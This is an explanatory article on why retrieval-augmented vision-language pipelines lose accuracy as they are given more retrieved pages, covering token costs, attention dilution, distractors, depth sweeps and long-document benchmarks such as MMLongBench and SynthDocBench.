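# How vision-language models and retrieval pipelines fail to use many retrieved documents

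## How a model answers questions from retrieved pages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions about documents it did not memorise in training. A search program, the retriever, searches a collection and picks out a few passages or pages that seem relevant to the question. A second program, the reader, receives these along with the question and writes the answer. The reader is either a language model, which takes in text, or a vision-language model, which also takes in images.

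Models often answer incorrectly, sometimes because the search was poor, but they can also fail when given the right page. Accuracy also tends to level off or fall as the model receives more documents, which *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes as a recurring observation. The cause could be the length of the input itself, competing content, page images too coarse to read, or weak reasoning across pages, and each needs a different fix.

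### One question, from index to answer

Norvik, an invented pump maker, has ten annual reports of fifty pages each. Somebody asks how much it spent on research in 2021. The answer, €48 million, is in a table on page 31 of the 2021 report.

Before any question arrives, the system indexes the collection. It divides the collection into units, here 500 pages, and runs each through a neural network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers. Items with similar meaning get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores every page by how closely the two lists match. *VisRAG* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) embeds an image of the whole page and uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists treated as vectors. One embedding per page is a crude summary when the evidence is a single table cell. Retrievers that follow the ColPali system therefore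 keep many embeddings per page, as *Argus-Retriever* (2026) explains, and compare the question with all of them.

The retriever then sorts the pages and passes on the top k, where k is the retrieval depth. A small k can leave out needed pages. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) reports that the best of six retrievers placed 53.7% of the needed pages at rank one, 81.0% in the top five and 87.9% in the top ten. Each search covered a single document, 48 pages long on average. Finding the right pages among ten nearly identical annual reports would probably be harder.

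So designers raise k to catch relevant pages they would otherwise miss, and accept the irrelevant pages that come with them. With k = 10, at least eight or nine of the pages Norvik's reader receives will be irrelevant to the answer. In working pipelines, accuracy often rises with k and then falls.

Finally, the system assembles a prompt from an instruction, the selected pages and the question, and the reader writes its answer. Some vision-language models accept only one image at a time. For these, Yu and colleagues either joined the pages side by side into one image or had the model answer from each page separately and kept the answer with the highest combined model confidence and retrieval score. A model that answers from each page separately cannot compare pages, because it never receives two together.

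### What a page costs

Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. The instruction, the pages, the question and the answer all count towards it.

A pipeline can give the model a retrieved page as text or as an image. To get the text, software either copies the text layer stored in the file or, for a scan, uses optical character recognition (OCR) to identify the letters in the image. OCR makes mistakes, and plain text loses most of what a chart shows. Yu and colleagues found that an image-based pipeline beat a text-based one by 20 to 40% in relative terms, though the models that answered the questions were from 2024.

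The model does not take in an image pixel by pixel. It cuts the image into small squares and turns these into visual tokens. In Anthropic's *Vision* guide the square is 28 by 28 pixels, so an image costs

$$\lceil \text{width}/28 \rceil \times \lceil \text{height}/28 \rceil$$

visual tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* works through an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch. It measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels and costs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. Older Claude models allow at most 1,568 per image, so the system shrinks the page before the model receives it, and small print may suffer. Newer ones allow 4,784 and take this page at full size.

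Other systems use far fewer visual tokens per page. According to Google's *Media resolution* page, Gemini 3 and 4 use 560 per PDF page by default, with settings from 280 to 1,120, and quality typically stops improving at 560. The open model Qwen3-VL uses about 459 at the medium setting chosen for the experiments in *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*. The text figures in this table come from the same experiments.

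| Form of the page | Tokens for one page | Tokens for fifty pages |
|---|---|---|
| Text layer copied from the file | 501 | about 25,000 |
| OCR text with table markup | 886 | about 44,000 |
| Image, Qwen3-VL, medium setting | 459 | about 23,000 |
| Image, Gemini 4, default setting | 560 | 28,000 |
| A4 scan at 130 DPI, newer Claude models | 2,145 | about 107,000 |

The number of text tokens in a page depends heavily on how dense the page is. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page, while its *PDF support* guide estimates 1,500 to 3,000. Claude also receives each PDF page as both text and an image, and both use tokens.

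### How attention divides itself

Nearly all current readers are transformers, a design from the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". Their central operation is attention. To process one token, the model compares it with the other tokens available to it, gives each a score for how well it matches, and mixes in information from all of them in proportion to those scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions:

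$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gets.

Suppose the model is about to write Norvik's figure and the context holds three tokens, "48" from the 2021 table, "45" from the 2020 table, and "pump", with attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, then divides each by their sum, 11.11, which gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The wrong year's figure gets about a quarter of the attention because it resembles the right one. The irrelevant "pump" still gets 9% because softmax never gives a share of exactly zero. Since the shares always sum to one, any token added to the context reduces the others' shares. This effect is called attention dilution, and it can grow with context length.

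A real model repeats this calculation many times in parallel in every layer, with different scores each time, so no single set of shares decides the answer.

### Gold pages and the pages around them

Page 31 is the gold page, meaning it contains evidence the correct answer needs. Every page the answer does not need is a distractor. The research table in the 2020 report is a hard negative because it has the same company, the same layout and nearly the same words as page 31, but not the answer. A page from a bread cookbook would be a random distractor, which is chosen without regard to the topic.

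In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse and gets a passage on the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. They call such passages "distracting" and collected them by taking the retriever's highest-scoring results that lacked the answer. A competent retriever therefore naturally returns these hard negatives alongside the gold page.

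A finding about "irrelevant documents" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the experimenters used, because the kind can change the result. Cuconasu and colleagues found that their distracting passages lowered accuracy, while adding random documents raised it by up to 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) traces much of that gain to how the original experiments ran their models, and reports no such gain for several modern instruction-tuned models.

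Annual reports usually print last year's figure beside this year's, so the 2022 report also contains the 2021 answer. A test that lists only page 31 as gold would count the page in the 2022 report as a distractor, even though it could help. Cuconasu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their data, where other passages may contain the answer but only one counts as gold.

Whether Norvik spent more on research in 2018 or in 2021 is a multi-hop question, because the answer requires two separate pieces of evidence. It has two gold pages. Evidence coverage is the share of the required gold pages that reaches the reader. If the retriever finds the 2021 table but misses the 2018 one, coverage is one half, and the reader can only guess. In an oracle setting, the experimenter skips retrieval and supplies exactly the two gold pages, so any remaining errors can't come from retrieval.

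### Selective integration and information overload

Answering the 2018-or-2021 question with ten pages in the context requires selective integration, which means picking out and combining the relevant items in a context while ignoring the rest. The reader has to find two tables, take one figure from each, compare them, and ignore the other eight pages.

Information overload is a fall in accuracy caused by adding material to a context that already holds the needed evidence. If $G$ is the set of gold pages and $D$ a set of distractors, overload means that accuracy is lower with $G$ and $D$ together than with $G$ alone. The condition that the evidence is already there matters because moving a pipeline from k = 5 to k = 10 may add both a missing gold page and several distractors, and the net change in accuracy then mixes the benefit of the gold page with the harm of the distractors. A clean test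 therefore holds the gold pages fixed. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* added up to eighteen other pages to complete sets of gold pages, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 54.4% to 43.2%.

"Overload" is a name for that measured drop, not an established mechanism, and several different mechanisms could produce the same numbers. Anthropic's *Context windows* guide calls a similar decline "context rot", a term that doesn't explain the cause either. The word "overload" also doesn't imply that the model is like a person with too much to read, since accuracy scores show only that it got worse with more input.

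### Four routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose the system reports that Norvik spent €45 million on research in 2021, but that is the 2020 figure. The system could have made this error in several ways.

The retriever may have missed page 31 and returned the 2020 table without the 2021 table, leaving the reader to answer from the pages it received. A better retriever or a larger k might fix this.

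Perhaps the model received page 31, but with too few visual tokens to tell a 48 from a 45. Legibility can greatly affect accuracy even when retrieval is perfect. *Loud and Clear* (2026) reports that on oracle pages from the SciEGQA benchmark, raising the visual budget from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens improved accuracy by 15.22 points. Five earlier methods had given the reader only about 700 to 2,700 tokens per question. An error in the oracle setting may therefore come from illegible input rather than faulty reasoning.

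Alternatively, page 31 arrived in readable form, but the reader took the figure from the 2020 table beside it. This is a selection failure. In a closely related failure, in-context interference, the model can identify the right table, but the distractors still cause an error. The two can't be told apart from the model's answer alone, so distinguishing them takes an experiment designed for that purpose.

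The remaining fault is a failure to combine facts. In the two-year question, the reader can correctly report the 2018 and 2021 figures when asked for each separately, and still name the wrong year as the larger. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models eight cards listing attributes such as cost, weight and colour, and asked for three that together met a set of limits. Gemma-3-27B recovered every fact correctly from the cards one at a time, yet only 19.75% of its selections were valid. Giving it the facts as text raised this to 33.50%, so poor vision explains only part of the problem. Finding the right cards does not seem to be the main difficulty either. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, returned the right cards 97.50% of the time when the prompt described them, but made a valid selection of its own only 12.25% of the time. This task is much harder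 than comparing two numbers, because the model has to search 56 possible choices under several limits.

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* sorts failures into representation, selection and reasoning, and counts both missed pages and distracting pages as selection failures. To explain overload, it is better to separate the two, because their obvious remedies conflict. A system that misses pages should retrieve more, but one whose reader answers from the wrong table should probably retrieve fewer.

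### Room for everything

Longer context windows seemed to resolve this conflict. If the whole collection fits in the prompt, nobody has to choose k, and no gold page is left out. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes the idea as pasting the corpus into the prompt, and says it challenges the premise that a system must retrieve and truncate before it answers. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) also says long windows reduce reliance on retrieval, particularly for whole books and compilations of documents.

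Some models now have context windows large enough to hold the text of hundreds of retrieved pages. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000. The text of all 500 pages of Norvik's reports, at 501 tokens per page, would fill about a quarter of either window. As images, at 2,145 tokens per page, the same pages would take 1.07 million tokens, slightly more than either window holds.

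But selecting pages still matters now that context windows have room for many documents. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* warns that a longer window lets in more irrelevant material, and Anthropic's guide to context windows says that "more context isn't automatically better". Researchers differ on where the main weakness lies. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* attributes some of the loss to length itself, while *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) names retrieval in its title, though it too notes that larger windows do not automatically improve reasoning. Pasting in all ten of Norvik's reports guarantees that the model receives page 31, but it also adds nine other research tables. It is not obvious why a model with room for all of them should do worse than one given page 31 alone.

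## What happens when working pipelines retrieve more

The most direct way to measure how extra pages affect accuracy is a depth sweep, which raises k in a complete pipeline and keeps everything else fixed. Accuracy most often rises over the first few items, flattens and then drops. The drop can start after a single document or after more than a hundred passages, and some pipelines were still improving at the largest k their designers tried.

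### Sweeps with text passages

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) ran one of the early sweeps with long-context models. Their questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of under 100 words and searched them with two retrievers, BM25 and e5. BM25 is an older method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, while e5 compares embeddings. On this collection, e5 had a relevant passage in its top 40 for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25.

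Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered questions from the search results. With e5, every model's accuracy rose at first as more documents were retrieved, then either fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell slightly. The same pattern appeared on a second set of questions, PopQA. Accuracy declined more with e5 even though it is the better retriever, which suggests that poor search is not the only problem.

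Special training did not remove all of the decline. Jin and colleagues trained a version of Gemma-2-9B on 200,000 examples of working from retrieved passages. It scored 62.8% with 10 passages, 62.9% with 20, 61.5% with 30 and 59.8% with 40. Forty passages fill about 8,000 tokens, a short prompt by current standards, so a reader can lose accuracy with inputs far shorter than a million tokens.

### Coverage times use

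A simple formula accounts for the rise and fall. Let R(k) be the chance that the needed evidence is among the k retrieved items, and U(k) the chance that the reader answers correctly when it is. Then accuracy is

$$A(k) = R(k) \times U(k)$$

R can't fall as k grows, because the top ten results include the top five. U usually does fall. Here is an example with invented figures:

| k | R(k) | U(k) | Accuracy |
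|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Suppose this pipeline gets 1,000 questions and its designer switches from retrieving five pages to retrieving ten. The retriever now finds the evidence for 80 more questions, and the reader answers 62% of those correctly, which adds about 50 correct answers. But the reader already had the evidence for 800 questions, and its success rate on those drops by ten points, so it loses 80 correct answers. Overall, the pipeline gives about 30 fewer correct answers.

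The same count gives the general condition. Say that one more page raises R by r and lowers U by u. The new accuracy is (R + r)(U − u), and this exceeds RU when

$$r\,(U-u) > R\,u$$

The left side is what the reader gains on newly covered questions, and the right side is what it loses on questions it could already answer. An equivalent form is

$$\frac{R(k+1)}{R(k)} > \frac{U(k)}{U(k+1)}$$

so another page helps only if R grows by a larger factor than U shrinks. Between five and ten pages in the example, R grows by a factor of 1.10 and U shrinks by a factor of 1.16. As R approaches its ceiling, r gets close to zero and even a small u is enough to lower accuracy.

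This makes the contrast between e5 and BM25 less odd. A strong retriever finds most of the evidence at small k, so a larger k adds little new evidence and may cause wrong answers to the many questions whose evidence was already retrieved. Its accuracy would fall sooner than BM25's even if its distractors were no worse.

Jin and colleagues tested distractors separately by giving the reader one gold passage plus passages that lacked the answer, taken from different retrievers or at random. Distractors from e5 did more harm than those from BM25 or random ones. On Natural Questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with hard negatives. For one question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, all five of e5's top distractors were on related subjects, compared with two of BM25's five. A strong retriever therefore probably makes adding passages less beneficial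 in both ways, because it leaves less to gain and returns more convincing wrong passages.

The formula ignores answers given from memory. It predicts zero accuracy when the evidence is missing, yet a model often knows the answer from training. *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on Natural Questions and got 26.9% exact matches with no passages at all, against 65.3% with the gold passages. On ConditionalQA, another question set, the figures were 1.8% and 49.4%. A fuller version adds a term for memory:

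$$A(k) = R(k)\,U(k) + (1 - R(k))\,M(k)$$

where M is the chance of a correct answer without the evidence. Retrieving the evidence for one more question now adds only U − M, since the model might have got it right anyway. If M were 0.27 in the example above, those 80 newly covered questions would bring about 28 extra correct answers instead of 50. M may also fall with k, if wrong passages talk the model out of an answer it knew.

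### Many short units or a few long ones

The size of each retrieved item matters as well as the number. *LongRAG* (Jiang, Ma and Chen, 2024) compared short passages with whole documents and with groups of linked Wikipedia articles. Grouping cut the Natural Questions collection from 22 million units to 600,000. The top group contained the answer 71.7% of the time, against 52.2% for the top passage. Retrieving four groups raised the rate to 86.3%, close to the 89.9% for 100 passages.

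For every unit size, there was a point past which adding more units lowered accuracy. This point was between 100 and 200 for passages, between 5 and 10 for documents, and between 4 and 8 for groups. Jiang and colleagues put the best input length at around 30,000 tokens in general, though they based this estimate on 200 test questions. The trained Gemma model was already declining at a length several times shorter, so the limit can't be the same for all readers.

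They say long units do better because a few of them bring in fewer hard negatives than hundreds of passages do. The results on two collections of long documents only partly support this. Qasper has questions about scientific papers, and MultiFieldQA-en has questions about legal, governmental and other documents. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

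| Given to the reader | Qasper | MultiFieldQA-en |
|---|---|---|
| 1 passage | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| 10 passages | 20.6 | 47.3 |
| 100 passages | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| 200 passages | 21.9 | 50.9 |
| 1 document | 26.3 | 49.4 |
| 2 documents | 25.9 | 50.2 |
| 5 documents | 23.9 | 57.5 |
| 10 documents | 21.6 | 56.8 |

On Qasper, retrieving a single paper scores best, and every further paper lowers the score. Whole papers beat 200-token passages there because one paper is often enough, but most of that advantage disappears when the reader gets a similar amount of text either way. Ten papers, which average 4,700 tokens each and total 47,000, score nearly the same as 200 passages, which total 40,000. On MultiFieldQA-en, whole documents keep an advantage at similar length, with five documents (about 35,000 tokens) scoring 57.5 and 200 passages scoring 50.9. Fewer hard negatives may not be the only reason,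 since a whole document also keeps the sentences around the evidence that a passage cuts off.

### Sweeps with page images

In image pipelines, accuracy also rises and then falls as k grows, usually peaking at a smaller k. Yu and colleagues gave the pages their retriever returned to several vision-language models and averaged accuracy over six sets of questions about charts, slides, infographics and other documents. The figures are percentages, and the last column shows the oracle setting.

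| Reader | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 49.3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 53.7 | 55.0 | – | – | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.1 | 58.3 | 59.0 | – | – | 73.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.0, pages joined into one image | 36.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 41.6 |

The first three models accept several images, and all three were still improving at three pages. Only MiniCPM-V 2.6 was tested with ten pages, and it did worse with ten than with one.

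Its average combines document types on which extra pages had very different effects. On slides, accuracy rose from 48.6% with one page to 51.8% with ten. On industrial documents, it rose from 60.2% with one page to 70.9% with three, then fell to 54.5% with ten. On infographics, it was best with one page, at 56.4%, and fell to 36.5% with ten.

U is unusually easy to isolate on the infographic questions, because the retriever placed the right image in its top ten for 97% of them and missing evidence can explain very little. Dividing the reader's 36.5% score by 97% gives a U of about 0.38. The same reader scored 63.7% when it received only the right image, so adding the nine other images made it lose roughly two in five of the answers it could otherwise give. The sweep doesn't show whether the loss came from their content or from the length of the input.

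Image resolution is an extra problem in the bottom row of the table. MiniCPM-V 2.0 takes a single image of up to 1.8 million pixels, so ten joined pages get about 180,000 pixels each, roughly 360 by 500, which is too coarse for most print. Accuracy on industrial documents fell from 39.4% with one page to 10.3% with ten. When the same model answered from each page separately, the average over all six sets fell only from 36.2% with one page to 35.5% with three. This suggests that illegible pages caused much of the loss, although reading pages separately also stops them from competing within one input.

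*VISOR* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that searches in several rounds, tested a newer reader, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different numbers of images on 500 questions about slide decks. Accuracy again rose and then fell as the reader received more images. Small sets of images often lacked some of the evidence, especially for multi-hop questions, while larger sets included more irrelevant slides. Given exactly the right slides, the model scored 67.0%, so even perfect retrieval would have left it wrong on about a third of the questions.

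Coverage grows slowly here, according to their figures for two other systems on the full set of 2,215 questions. The system that always fetches three slides retrieved all the needed ones for 80.2% of questions, and the one that always fetches ten did so for 91.3%. By the condition above, this 14% relative gain in R helps overall only if U falls by less than about 12%.

*mRAG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest advice to retrieve little, concluding that it is best to give the answering model only the most relevant document. In its task, unlike in page reading, each question comes with a photograph, say of a plant or a landmark, and the answer is in a Wikipedia article. After a second model re-sorted the search results, the right article was first for 66.4% of questions and in the top five for 80.8%. Even so, Qwen2-VL-7B did slightly worse with five articles than with one.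 The share of its answers accepted as correct fell by 2.11 points with GPT-4.1 as judge and by 0.17 points with InternVL3.

The judges' marks all show no benefit from five articles, but the size of the harm is uncertain. GPT-4.1 accepted 41.8% of the one-article answers and InternVL3 only 17.7%, so a difference of 0.17 points means little. By GPT-4.1's marks, and ignoring memory, U fell from about 0.63 to 0.49, enough to cancel the whole gain in coverage. The number of documents needed also depends on the kind of question. One document may be enough to find the height of a tower, but comparing Norvik's research spending in 2018 and 2021 requires more than one if the two figures are on different pages.

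### Newer sweeps, including some that keep rising

Most of these readers date from 2024. More recent sweeps still often find a peak, although a better reader should lose less with each added page. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that performance on the long-context benchmark NoLiMa rises and then falls as text chunks are added, and also attributes this to better recall followed by interference from distractors. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) finds a peak for page images too, and uses five pages in its main experiments. One of its retrievers had at least one evidence page in the top five for 92 to 95% of questions on the LongDocURL benchmark, whatever the document's length. Retrieving more than five pages can therefore add little coverage, at least for questions that need a single page.

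*Healthier LLMs* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about public health guidance, and most did best with three or five retrieved chunks. Llama-3.3-70B was the exception and still gained slightly at ten, but a small gain in one model is too little to show that larger models peak later. Memory also matters a great deal on this test. GPT-4.5 had scored 92.5% without retrieval, so retrieval has little room to improve scores.

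The most useful recent result on images comes from a side experiment in *KohakuRAG* (2026), in which the reader model, Grok-4.1-fast, received either the retrieved images or only their captions. Sending the images raised the score from 0.875 to 0.887 when there were two, but lowered it from 0.881 to 0.853 when there were eight. Retrieval depth was the same within each comparison, so the change in score came from sending images instead of captions. *KohakuRAG* suggests that the images diluted the context. Images take up more tokens than captions and also contain details that captions leave out, and either could have caused the lower score with eight images.

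Other pipelines benefit from retrieving more. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) tested multi-hop questions and found that retrieving ten BM25 passages recovered much of what was lost with five on HotpotQA and 2Wiki. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B answered only 36.0% of questions exactly even with ten passages, compared with 62.3% on HotpotQA. MuSiQue's questions need longer chains of evidence, and a short list of results often misses part of the chain. Ten passages came to only about 1,000 to 1,500 tokens in these tests, so length was not much of a concern.

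*LooGLE v2* (2025) tests models on questions whose evidence is spread across long texts. Models generally scored higher when they received more chunks, except on texts of over 256,000 tokens with 64 or 128 chunks. The paper's tentative explanation for this exception is that cutting the middle out of overlong inputs removed vital information. Even so, retrieval generally lowered scores on this benchmark, presumably because even a long list of chunks left out material needed to answer the questions.

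The most surprising rise is in *IRPAPERS* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers. Five retrieved pages led to higher scores than the single gold page, both as text and as images, although they used more than four times as many tokens. Some of the other pages probably supplied supporting details, as Norvik's 2022 report would, rather than acting as distractors. An oracle score based on one labelled page is therefore not always the highest score possible.

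These rising curves fit the condition for adding a page, since either coverage was still growing quickly or the labels understated how useful the extra pages were. No single k is best for every pipeline. Most of the named readers are small or mid-sized models, so these results don't show where the peak lies for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Several changes behind one curve

A larger k adds gold pages and distractors, but it also lengthens the input, which roughly doubles between five pages and ten. Most prompts put the question last, so each added page pushes the best-ranked page further from it. If the system has a fixed budget of visual tokens, every page also becomes coarser. Any of these changes could lower U, and a depth sweep makes all of them at once.

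The formula doesn't separate them either. With memory left out, U is just accuracy divided by R, so the formula fits any curve, whatever the cause. U can fall even when the extra pages do no harm. Suppose the reader correctly answers 72% of the 800 questions covered at k = 5, and still gets all of those right at k = 10. The 80 questions that the larger k adds are probably harder, since the retriever ranked their evidence low, and the reader might get only 40% of them right. U then falls from 0.72 to 0.69.

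In that case, accuracy would still rise, from 0.58 to 0.61. An actual drop in accuracy is stronger evidence, because it means the larger context turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. But it doesn't show why. A sweep that holds the gold pages fixed rules out coverage as the cause, but length and competition still increase together.

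## What benchmarks of long and many-document visual input measure

A depth sweep shows how one pipeline behaves on one collection. To compare readers, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of documents and questions with known answers. In some benchmarks for long visual input, the reader must find a target among unrelated images. In others, it must answer questions about long real documents or about synthetic documents whose features the designer sets.

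The results depend heavily on the model's age. On a benchmark from October 2026, the best models lost only two to four points when the needed pages came with at most two others, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, lost 26 points.

### Targets hidden among unrelated images

The simplest design is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which began with text. The tester inserts a short fact, the needle, into a long unrelated essay and asks the model to recall it. Visual Haystacks applied the idea to photographs. The model has to search an album for the image that shows a target object, or for several such images in a harder version. MM-NIAH hides text or images in long web pages, and also asks models to count the needles or reason about them. According to *MMLONGBENCH* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), these tests are popular because they are easy to build and control. A program can generate a haystack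 of any length and put the needle anywhere in it.

Needle tests are also easier than real document work. In a needle test made from Norvik's reports, page 31 might sit among holiday photographs, so the model could find it by looking for any table, without having to tell the 2021 table from the 2020 one. Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SynthDocBench* that such tests are too easy for frontier models and poorly predict how well a model reasons in practical tasks.

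The strongest models have nearly solved even a harder version of the needle test when the input is text. MRCR v2 puts eight similar needles in one long conversation, and the model has to reproduce the right one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the longer inputs. We can't assume the same for page images, because OpenAI's launch results include no test on long visual documents.

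### Questions over long real documents

*MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024), one of the most widely used tests of this kind, has over a thousand questions about 135 PDFs that average 47.5 pages. About a third of the questions need evidence from more than one page, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

A model's skill at reading single pages is a poor predictor of its score on MMLongBench-Doc. Qwen3-VL-235B and InternVL3-78B score 96.5% and 95.1% on DocVQA, a benchmark of single-page questions, but 57.0% and 24.3% on MMLongBench-Doc.

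The public ranking is out of date. In August 2026, OpenIXCLab's *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* listed only 19 models, and the best score, 61.9, belonged to a model from November 2025. Sourati and colleagues also estimate that 29% of the benchmark's questions closely resemble another question in the set, compared with under 3% in their own benchmark.

MMLongBench-Doc uses each document at its natural length. A 100-page document differs from a 20-page one in subject, layout and probably the difficulty of its questions, so a difference in scores between the two is weak evidence about the effect of length. MMLongBench, a separate benchmark, addresses this by presenting every example at five lengths, from 8K to 128K tokens. These lengths include both text and images, with each 28-by-28-pixel square of an image counted as one token. Wang and colleagues tested 46 models on the benchmark's 13,331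 examples.

Wang and colleagues set the length of a document question by cutting pages from both ends of a long document, always keeping the pages with the answer. They pad a short document with randomly chosen other documents and name the relevant one in the prompt. The input therefore contains all the evidence at every length, which a depth sweep can't guarantee. Another category asks about photographs, for example who designed the building in a picture. For these questions, they surround the passage that has the answer with other Wikipedia passages, which they find by searching for the name of the person or thing shown. They leave out any of these that contain the answer or the name.

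| Reader | Documents, 8K | Documents, 128K | Photo questions, 8K | Photo questions, 128K | Needles, 8K | Needles, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 59.2 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 79.6 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.5 | 59.3 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.5 | 70.4 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 69.2 | 53.8 | 64.3 | 46.9 | 63.9 | 38.9 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B got worse in every category. Since the evidence was present throughout, their drops on document questions count as information overload as defined earlier. But Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about a point on the same questions, so 128K tokens of pages don't always cause a large loss. For the other two models, the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of competing content.

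Averages over the whole benchmark can mislead because they mix gains and losses, as accuracy does in a depth sweep. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall average rose from 73.5 at 8K to 77.2 at 128K because of the summarisation tests. Wang and colleagues cut those documents off at the chosen length, so shorter inputs left out pages the model needed to summarise. Its summarisation score rose from 32.0 to 65.3 as more of each document fitted in. Without that category, its average fell from 83.9 to 80.2.

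### Synthetic reports with known contents

In real documents, length, layout and the form of the evidence vary together. SynthDocBench tries to separate them by generating its own documents. The software gathers material on a topic and writes a report in one of six layouts, such as a magazine, a dashboard or an academic paper. In 40% of cases it picks the layout at random, so that a model can't guess the layout from the subject. It draws each chart from stored values and derives the answers from the same values, so nobody has to read the chart to find the correct answer.

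The benchmark contains 200 reports, which average 51 pages, 20,600 words and 17 charts, and 1,788 questions of three types. Chart questions are about a single chart or table. Chart-and-text questions require a chart and a statement from another section. Multi-hop questions require two to four pieces of evidence to be combined. The models received only images of the pages. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as correct.

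| Reader | All questions | Chart | Chart and text | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.725 | 0.759 | 0.628 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 0.655 | 0.713 | 0.561 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.586 | 0.642 | 0.503 | 0.611 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.423 | 0.425 | 0.387 | 0.457 |
| GPT-4o | 0.386 | 0.457 | 0.342 | 0.360 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.383 | 0.456 | 0.296 | 0.397 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.250 | 0.337 |
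| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.067 | 0.012 |

Seven of the eight models did worst when they had to combine a chart with text. Verma and colleagues also examined 109 questions that the models failed badly. Most often, the models found the right chart but read a wrong value from it. One chart shows that a program for detecting AI-written text caught 26% of it and missed 74%. When asked what share the program missed, GPT-4o answered 43%, which isn't in the chart. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 26%, the value of the neighbouring segment.

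The abstract says that accuracy fell sharply as documents got longer, but the paper has no breakdown of accuracy by length. The reports range from 24 to 91 pages, though the amount of text varies much less, from about 17,400 to 25,100 words. The list of contributions instead attributes the decline to harder evidence and deeper reasoning across five difficulty levels. That decline is uneven, with GPT-5.4 scoring 0.231 on the easiest level, 0.501 on the middle one and 0.259 on the hardest.

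SynthDocBench is therefore good evidence that many models misread charts in 50-page reports, but not that they would do better with 25 pages or with the chart alone. Gemini's lead also warrants some caution, since Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their charts, drawn with web software, may resemble ones in Gemini's training data.

### Where the evidence sits

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reports the best-known position effect. Liu and colleagues moved the passage with the answer to different places in a list of text passages. The models of the time did best when that passage was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. For a retrieval pipeline, this would mean that both the choice of pages and their order matter.

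Later benchmark designers often controlled for position. In one set of photo questions, Wang and colleagues inserted the gold passage at six evenly spaced positions so that no single position could determine a model's score.

Verma and colleagues looked for the effect in page images. They grouped the chart questions by whether the chart came in the first, middle or last third of its report's charts.

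| Reader | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.788 | 0.717 | 0.784 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.440 | 0.419 | 0.468 |
| GPT-4o | 0.489 | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.418 | 0.342 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 0.820 | 0.635 | 0.660 |
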